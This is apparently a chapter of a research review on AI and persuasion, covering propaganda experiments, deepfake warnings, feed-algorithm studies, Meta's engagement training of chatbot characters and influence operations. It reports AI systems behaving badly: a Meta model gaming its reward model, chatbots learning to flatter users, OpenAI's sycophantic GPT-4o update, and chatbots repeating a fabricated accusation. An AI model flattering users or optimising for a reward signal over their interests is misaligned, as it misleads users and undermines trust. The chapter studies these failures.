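The early benchmark for machine-written propaganda used GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns probably backed by Russia or Iran. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each, and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each original article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico.

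| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of GPT-3's three articles on each topic, from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3 was therefore almost as persuasive as the people whose work it imitated, and with a little human editing it was equally persuasive. Some of the lead in the last row may be luck, because the researchers identified the best articles by how much readers agreed after reading them. A propagandist would also have to run a similar survey to find them.

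Both kinds of article had large effects, but most readers had probably never considered whether Saudi Arabia would pay for the wall, and they answered the question just after reading that it would. People are easier to persuade of an obscure claim than of one they already have views about. Persuasion didn't seem to require much trust, though, since only 38.7% of readers considered the original articles trustworthy.

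*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another GPT-3 experiment, in which 697 people judged tweets. They couldn't tell which ones a machine had written, and they were slightly worse at recognising false tweets as false when GPT-3 had written them (89%, compared with 92% for tweets written by people). Propagandists may benefit more from being able to produce more material. *Generative propaganda* reports that one state-backed website published more articles, on a broader range of subjects, after it adopted AI tools.

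Video experiments have produced bigger effects, although the people in the videos were fictional. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. In the fake version, software replaced one actor's face with another's. A later experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat. Some participants saw a specific warning beforehand that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The table shows how many people concluded from the video that the person had done what they confessed to.

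| What people saw | Official took a bribe | Influencer ate meat |
|---|---|---|
| Real video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Fake video, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake video, flagged as fake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Real video, with noise covering the confession | 10.4% | Not tested |

Each group had only 34 to 60 people, so small differences between the figures mean little. But people who weren't warned relied on the fake confessions about as much as on the real ones.

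### Influence after a warning

About half the people who saw a warning that the video confession was fake still relied on it. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at the warned participants who agreed that the video was fake. Across three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of these people still concluded from the video that the person had done what they confessed to.

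The specific warning removed a little over 60% of the fake video's influence. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the official's average rating was 2.14 after the video with no warning, 0.62 after the same video with the warning, and −0.29 when noise covered the confession.

A reasonable objection is that John Carter is fictional, so participants may have treated the question about his guilt as a question about a story in which the confession was the only evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested it. People might judge a real neighbour or mayor quite differently.

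*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician of driving the car, while a control group saw no video. People who saw the video with a deepfake warning were still more likely than the control group to consider the politician guilty. Even when the researchers also introduced the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions, about half of the video's effect remained.

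The researchers suggest that a discredited accusation leaves a gap in people's understanding of what happened, which they fill with whatever information they have, and the story named no other suspect. Some of the remaining belief may also be reasonable, because the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", and someone who took that literally might stay a little more suspicious of the politician than before. But the wording of a warning can't explain why Clark and Lewandowsky's viewers agreed that the confession was fake and relied on it anyway.

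Warnings can also make people trust true content less. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly flagged the real video of the official, the share of people who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. People ought to rely less on a video when a warning they trust flags it, so the fault lies with whoever issues a wrong warning. The effect of a general reminder that deepfakes exist is harder to defend. It lowered the official's guilt rating after the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, even though it didn't make people more likely to think that the video was fake. The researchers advise against such reminders.

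In a 2025 study by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, cited by Clark and Lewandowsky, labels that said only that content was AI-generated reduced belief in it but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. Spearing and colleagues discuss research on the risk that people who see labels on some posts may assume unlabelled ones are accurate. Other studies have found that warnings about AI content reduce trust in both true and false information. The evidence doesn't show which of these reactions is more common.

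Governments have nevertheless made labels a central part of their response. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India has required online intermediaries to label synthetic content prominently since February 2026, and the EU has required people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose it since August. Scammers are unlikely to comply with the EU rule. These experiments suggest that labels will substantially reduce the harm from fakes that carry them, but won't eliminate it.

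### When liars call real evidence fake

When people know that evidence can be faked, someone embarrassed by real evidence can claim it is fake. Researchers call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested for it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal over an arguably insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two from each party.

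In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or issued a denial written by the researchers. One version of the denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Among people who had read about the scandal, these false denials raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The denials worked on members of both parties, including opponents of the politician's party.

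When people had watched the scandal on video, the denials mostly failed. Three of four tests showed no detectable gain, and the exception was a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. That experiment took place just after an election, when party feeling was high. People had also become more aware of deepfakes, as the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% in February 2021 to 8%. The researchers can't say whether either of these explains the result. The denials also differed in wording, since the politician called the video a deepfake but only called the written story false. Some people may find it harder to believe that somebody made a deepfake than that a reporter got something wrong.

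It isn't clear how much of the liar's dividend depends on fears about fakes. Politicians who called a scandal misinformation won more support than those who apologised, but not detectably more than those who simply denied it, as politicians have long done. The claims of misinformation also didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44% of people believed the politician had made the remark when there was no response, compared with about 35% after a denial. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no such change. A single false claim of misinformation didn't reduce people's trust in the media compared with no response.

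The reassuring results for video are at least four years old and predate Sora 2 and Veo 3. In late 2025, participants in Xue and colleagues' study called more than a third of real clips AI-generated, so a politician who calls a genuine recording fake may find a more receptive audience today. Those participants were looking for fakes, though, and had no politician to defend. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which studies people in Sudan who reject genuine material as fake, favours motivated reasoning as the explanation, meaning that people call a recording fake because they dislike what it shows. If so, better detection skills would do little to stop them.

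### What impersonation adds to a falsehood

An impersonator lies with someone else's credibility. Deborah Del Mastro had no reason to trust the stranger who telephoned her, but she had excellent reason to believe her daughter's voice, which had been reliable evidence of her daughter's presence for years. Impersonation is an awkward case for definitions of manipulation that require someone to exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a lapse in reasoning, because the caller exploited her reasonable habit of trusting that voice.

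In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, people who heard the fake witness introduced as a respected local doctor judged the politician guiltier than people who heard her introduced as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The two groups were equally likely to think the video was a deepfake. The experiment had no neutral introduction for comparison, so the doctor's title may have increased her influence, or the convictions may have reduced it.

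Impersonation wrongs the person impersonated as well as the person deceived. The person deceived loses the chance to judge the matter on real evidence. The person impersonated appears to say something they never said, and then has to persuade people whose opinion may matter to them that they didn't say it. Warning viewers doesn't fully protect the person impersonated. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, people who watched the official's fake confession with a warning rated him 1.3 points less suitable for public office, on the seven-point scale, than people who couldn't hear any confession.

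The second wrong doesn't depend on damage to a reputation. Nobody thought worse of Del Mastro's daughter, but the caller used her voice without her consent to frighten her own mother. He also made the voice less useful to her, because her mother now has a reason to hesitate if she ever does call for help.

Either wrong can occur without the other. A candidate who authorises a chatbot to write in his style has no complaint, but a voter who thinks the candidate is typing might. An openly satirical deepfake may deceive no one and still humiliate the person it shows. A fake can also wrong someone who never appears in it, as Spearing and colleagues' witness would have wronged a real politician. The researchers also warn that trying to weaken a deepfake by attacking the credibility of the person shown could harm that person's reputation over words they never spoke. That would add to the wrong the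 impersonator had already done them.

### Repetition, familiar sources and choice

Most of these belief experiments showed people one article or video and questioned them minutes later. Goldstein and colleagues note that AI lets propagandists cheaply produce many articles that tell the same story in different words, so that they look like the views of separate people. If repetition adds to the effect, experiments with a single article underestimate the influence of such a campaign.

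People also normally know something about who is speaking and who passed the message on. Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners out of their videos so that opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results, and the deepfake experiments used people no participant had heard of. A fake might be more convincing when it comes from a trusted friend, but a fake of a well-known politician might seem out of character. Barrington and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people distinguished real from fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time, much better than their own listeners did with strangers' voices.

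Participants in an experiment can't scroll past the video. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded people who couldn't answer a question about what it had said, which is sensible when testing the effect of a message but leaves out everyone who would have ignored it. Outside the experiment, a viewer can check another source, which would weaken a fake's influence, or stick to outlets that never mention the correction, which would preserve it.

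None of these experiments included a follow-up with participants weeks later. Most of the persuasive effect of the political chatbots in section 5 had faded after several months. The effect of a fake confession might fade in the same way, or people might forget the warning and remember the confession.

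## Field studies of feeds and chatbots built for engagement

A product may influence people less in everyday use, when they are free to ignore what it shows them, than in a trial, but its influence may also build up over weeks or months. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly for social media feeds than for chatbots.

### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But over three months, their political knowledge,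 dislike of the opposing party and other key attitudes did not change detectably compared with users who kept the ranked feed.

A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced people's exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The reduction also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

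These results count against the idea that feed algorithms control what people think, but the comparison group in the first experiment was unusual. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the study to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. They estimate that these sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. So for part of the study, users who kept the algorithm saw less untrustworthy news than they normally would have. This mainly undermines the finding that a chronological feed shows people more untrustworthy content, and it doesn't show that the ordinary algorithm would have changed anyone's attitudes.

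The Facebook experiment also tested only the effect of turning off an algorithm people were used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The table shows each group's views at the end.

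| View at the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on increased the average share of people's policy priorities that were Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. This figure doesn't measure how many people changed sides. The algorithm also made people 5.5 points more likely to believe the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

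When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. That is a third of the effect that a single open conversation about basic income had in Velez and colleagues' trial, though the two studies measured different attitudes. The researchers detected no change in party identification or dislike of the other party.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes, although that part of the study had three times as many participants.

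### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users then follow those accounts. Among people who began on the chronological feed and shared their account details, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch.

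These choices also affect the chronological feed, which consists of posts from followed accounts. After the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the other group's. Most long-time users of the algorithm had presumably made such choices before the study began, so switching it off didn't remove the accounts it had led them to.

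This could reconcile the two experiments, because the Facebook users had also used an algorithmic feed before researchers removed it. It also fits a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook became less polarised, since they lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm.

The table fits this explanation too, since people who switched to the algorithm ended up with views close to those of its long-time users. But people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain some of it.

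The estimates are also imprecise, because only about 1,200 people began on the chronological feed. The 4.7-point effect, for example, could plausibly be between 0.7 and 8.7 points. The researchers didn't later check whether the people who had switched to the algorithm kept their new opinions. They inferred persistence from the people who switched the algorithm off.

It isn't clear why the shift was in a conservative direction. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithm also showed less than half as many posts from news organisations and more from political activists. Elon Musk had bought the company the year before, and a platform's owner can influence what its algorithm favours. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-leaning content under its previous owners too.

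Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking posts by engagement. On this view, the algorithm promotes whatever political content gets the most reactions, which happened to be conservative in this setting. A similar algorithm could favour the left in another country.

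### What people react to and what they want

An algorithm that predicts engagement might simply be showing people what they want to see. For example, studies found that viewers of extreme YouTube channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had previously thought that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023 to separate people's choices from the algorithm's. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

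| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How the tweet made them feel about the other side | −0.17 |
| How the tweet made them feel about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

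Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. People therefore spent more time with a feed whose political tweets they said they wanted less. This is some of the best evidence that engagement ranking exploits reactions that people don't endorse. But the difference in stated preference was small and applied only to political tweets, and some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy conflict.

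Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets according to what each person said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. A version that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets also largely avoided the problem.

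### Removing hostile posts

Participants in the audit rated their feelings just after seeing each tweet, so their answers don't show whether the feelings lasted. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a longer period in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), changing what people saw on X for a week during the 2024 election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that had at least four.

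In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after their experiment ended, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

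The change in warmth was modest, at 2 degrees out of 100, though the researchers' comparison to about three years of the national trend makes it sound large. Nobody knows whether the change lasted. Still, about three-quarters of participants reported that the extension had no effect on their experience of X, so if a platform had made the same change, few people would have noticed.

This result seems to conflict with the seven-week study, in which X's algorithm had no detectable effect on feelings towards the other party, but the two studies tested different things. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure to hostile posts specifically and recruited only people whose feeds contained a certain amount of politics. Switching X's algorithm on or off changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see. A feed could therefore affect hostility between parties even if the choice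 between these two feeds doesn't.

The evidence is mixed on whether a platform would lose much engagement by removing hostile posts. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. Flagged posts also got no more engagement than other political posts, though political posts got more than non-political ones. *Science* published a revised version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In that version, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If the loss is small, a company could accept it, but training a system only on engagement would still favor keeping the hostile posts.

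### How Meta trained chatbots for engagement

A feed chooses among existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write something new for each reader. Meta lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model behind these characters to be more engaging. Starting from its Llama 3.1 model, Meta built 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

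Meta measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engages with the characters. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. For each measure, the gain is

gain = 100 × (average with the new version ÷ average with the old version − 1)

If people used the characters on an average of 2 days a week with the old version and 2.18 days with the new one, breadth would rise by 9%.

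Nobody can calculate these figures until people have used a model for a while, so they can't be used to score single replies during training. Meta therefore built reward models as a substitute. The process worked roughly as follows:

1. Trained annotators compared two possible replies from a character and chose the more engaging one.
2. A preference model learned to give each reply a score that predicted these choices.
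3. Other models learned from real users' behaviour to predict, for instance, whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
4. Chat models wrote several replies to messages from real conversations, the reward models ranked them, and Meta trained the next version to imitate the best.
5. Reinforcement learning then made replies with high preference scores more likely.
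6. Meta gave the new version to randomly chosen users for a week and compared their engagement with that of users who had the old version.

The preference model in step 2 treats the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B as

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that annotators actually made become as probable as possible.

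### What Meta's tests found

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains in a one-week test were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth alone can mislead. Suppose 60 people send an average of 20 messages each, and a new version drives away the 20 lightest users, who had sent 5 each. The remaining 40 people average 27.5 messages, so depth rises by 37.5% even though total messages fall from 1,200 to 1,100. Breadth would also fall, so it is worth reporting both. Meta's most successful versions raised both, so the loss of light users is unlikely to explain their gains.

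The twelfth version failed even though a reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, an unusually high rate. Breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model instead of replies that users liked, and they were also full of emojis. Meta then decided to treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

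Nie and colleagues also concluded that models of user behaviour were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters tended to flatter them or wish them good night. A model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter, as ChatGPT had.
- People rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did reward the answer that followed, so the signal favoured long answers over useful questions.
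- Ratings varied with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or a request for an image, so a model could predict them without judging the reply.
- The models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta still used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation to help rank replies in step 4, so users' approval continued to influence training, but less directly.

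Even without these signals, the process as a whole would select for engagement. For example, Meta chose between two methods of reinforcement learning partly by testing which produced more engagement. This resembles the population-based training in section 3, where copying the most successful programs revealed an incentive that ordinary training had hidden. If a version happened to keep people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving, it would do better in a one-week engagement test. But with so few versions, this selection is much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

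Some of the gains have innocent explanations. Adding image generation increased breadth by 1.7%. The share of ordinary requests that the model wrongly refused fell from over 20% to under 5%, and people may well come back more often to a character that answers them. The change in tone is harder to judge, because the share of replies with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which could reflect friendliness, flattery or both.

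Nie and colleagues tracked refusals, formatting, tone and how well characters followed instructions, but not users' beliefs. Their results therefore can't show whether people returned because the characters were better company or because the characters had learned tactics like those in De Freitas and colleagues' audit of companion apps.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering version of GPT-4o described in section 1 is a clearer case of a chatbot changing for the worse. OpenAI's update combined the new reward for users' ratings with fresher data and better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal. It also found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was common.

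Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

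The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward also came from thumbs ratings. If users approve of flattery, a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so a useful check needed a measure that could go wrong in different ways from the reward.

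OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when user tests look good.

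The episode gives some real-world support to the training experiments in section 4, in which models learned to flatter when users' approval was the reward. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with the same update without the new reward. It also didn't report how the update affected what users believed or decided. Trials have found that flattery makes people more confident that they are right, so the update probably influenced some users, though how much is unknown.

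### From engagement to manipulation

It is well established that companies optimise feeds and some chatbots for engagement, and that this changes what people see. There is good evidence from X that such a feed can change some political opinions. Studies of chatbots in use cover engagement and flattery, while the evidence of a link to changed beliefs comes from separate trials.

Even where influence is clear, it may not be manipulation. Under the definition suggested in Section 2, influence is manipulative if it weakens people's reasoning and persists because it works. X's algorithm promotes posts that people are likely to react to, and it would presumably promote the same posts if nobody's opinion of Zelensky changed. The shift in opinions would meet the second condition only if it made users more engaged and the algorithm had learned to exploit this. People did use X more after switching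 to the algorithm, but the study doesn't show that their new opinions were the reason.

The case that the anger in the feed is manipulative is stronger. Angry posts rank high because people react to them, and users say they want fewer of the political posts the algorithm picks. This doesn't prove that the posts weaken anyone's reasoning, since people can have good reasons to be angry about politics. Manipulation is easier to show on Klenk's definition, because a score that predicts reactions doesn't measure whether a post gives the reader a reason for anything.

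The evidence about intent is more limited. Meta openly aimed to increase engagement, but nothing in its report suggests that it aimed to change users' beliefs. OpenAI's mistake looks more like carelessness than a plan to flatter people. Bagchi and colleagues mention that some Facebook employees claimed the company ended its emergency measures against misinformation for the sake of growth. If so, Facebook knowingly accepted a more misleading feed, which would deserve serious criticism even if the company never wanted to mislead anyone.

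Companies could settle many of these questions with experiments they already know how to run. Meta typically gives a new version of its chatbot to 10% of users and keeps another 10% on the old one. It could survey both groups about their beliefs before and after the test, and run the test for months instead of a week. Adding a third group that used a model never trained for engagement would show how engagement training affects people. Meta could also check conversation records to see whether the model treats vulnerable users differently, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did when only 2% of its users rewarded harmful advice.

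Outside researchers can do part of this work with Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension, which lets them rearrange a feed without the platform's permission. But they can't use it to retrain a company's chatbot or find out when the company has changed its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms don't publicly register major changes, so the systems being compared may change partway through even a carefully planned study.

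Some effects would be hard to measure even if a company cooperated fully. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts will also appear in chronological feeds. An experiment comparing users of algorithmic and chronological feeds would miss this part of the algorithm's influence, because both groups would see the angrier posts. To detect it, a company would have to change the algorithm for whole communities that have little contact with one another, and track what people write as well as what they read.

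## Case reports and surveys from campaigns, scams and elections

An influence operation is an organised campaign that hides its source in order to shape opinion. The people who run one intend to change beliefs, whereas when companies train feeds and chatbots for engagement, any change in users' beliefs is usually a by-product. Most of what outsiders know about these operations comes from the organisations that caught them, such as AI companies and firms that track online falsehoods. Investigators can often work out who ran an operation and what it published, and sometimes how many people saw it, but they can rarely tell what those people believed afterwards.

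### A front research centre and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The first, a Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators controlled the centre through a fabricated identity and recruited local researchers, who apparently worked in good faith without knowing who employed them. These researchers, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published.

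NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used the chatbot to write progress reports for their superiors. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

In one of those reports, the operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school held such an event. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera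 from entry. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has seen, because a political figure responded publicly.

The politician's response shows that the story travelled from Lima to Poland, but the politician may already have held the same view of Bandera's admirers. The operatives also had a reason to impress their superiors, and OpenAI found that they took credit for some events they had nothing to do with. AI seems to have contributed little to the hoax, since people were impersonating officials long before ChatGPT.

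AI was more useful to the second operation, "Bogus Bylines", which came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, many of them about the war between the United States and Iran. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though no one has reported how many of them read the articles.

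The outlets also differed in how carefully they checked what they published. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British publication. Another fake author appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but in a section where anyone can post without review. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

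The articles could mislead readers without being false. Readers could assess the arguments in a fake journalist's article as they would in any opinion piece, but they couldn't allow for the author's motives. Hiding those motives comes close to hidden influence as Susser and colleagues define it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, describes another case, in which a supposed Israel-based think tank promoted misattributed research under the names of real researchers.

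OpenAI can only catch people who use its services, so its reports miss any operation that runs an open model on its own computers. The company also has an interest in finding that its product did little harm. However, news outlets confirmed important parts of both accounts, including the school event and the fake authors' articles.

### What a propaganda site gained from AI

OpenAI's cases don't show how an operation would have done without AI. *Generative propaganda*, by Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025), comes closer by comparing one website's work before and after it adopted AI tools. The site had ties to Russia and posed as an American news outlet. Its output grew in volume and range, as mentioned in section 7.

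The researchers also asked people to read articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so the site increased its output without any obvious loss of quality. This is better evidence than GPT-3's performance in a laboratory, because real propagandists chose the tools and the topics. But the study compares only one site before and after it adopted AI, and the site may have changed its staff or its aims at the same time. The researchers also gave the articles to the survey participants, so the survey can't show whether anyone read the extra articles online.

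### A fake accuser in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a young man accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. Talarico had taught at the school named in the post. The account used the name and likeness of Zyon Lewis, a real former pupil. *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (Lead Stories, 2026) reports that Lewis told the fact-checkers by telephone that he was not the man in the video, and that Talarico had never abused him and had been a great teacher. Lewis suspected that somebody had used pictures and posts from his Facebook page to make the video.

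Lead Stories also ran the post's two videos through a detection tool, which rated both more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. Such tools can be wrong, so Lewis's denial is the stronger evidence.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the Talarico video in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers, including Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. In 2024, the group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published a week after the Talarico video, described videos that misused real people's names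 and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

No one has measured how many voters believed the accusation. Suppose, for illustration, that one viewer in five was a Texas voter and that one in 100 of those switched from Talarico to his opponent. Those 1,700 people would change the margin by 3,400 votes, or about 0.04 percentage points in a race with eight million voters. The true effect could be many times larger or close to zero, but a large audience doesn't by itself imply a large effect on the result.

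The video's false claim also spread through other companies' AI products. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether Talarico had ever faced such an accusation. Microsoft's Copilot repeated the falsehood, and so did Google's Gemini and the AI Overview that appears above Google's search results. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter.

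A person who saw the video on X could at least notice the stiff face and the unfamiliar account. Someone who asked a chatbot would get the accusation without these clues, from a source they might consider neutral. Even a reply that a former pupil had accused him would have been misleading unless it explained where the accusation came from.

### Old falsehoods and new ones

In other tests that year, chatbots looked much more reliable. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, gave six chatbots false claims about elections, such as that voting machines were rigged. Ahmed (2026), who worked on the tests, writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed. The chatbots made smaller mistakes, however. Claude correctly rejected the idea that bribing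 one election worker could rig an election, but it added that ballots are counted only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

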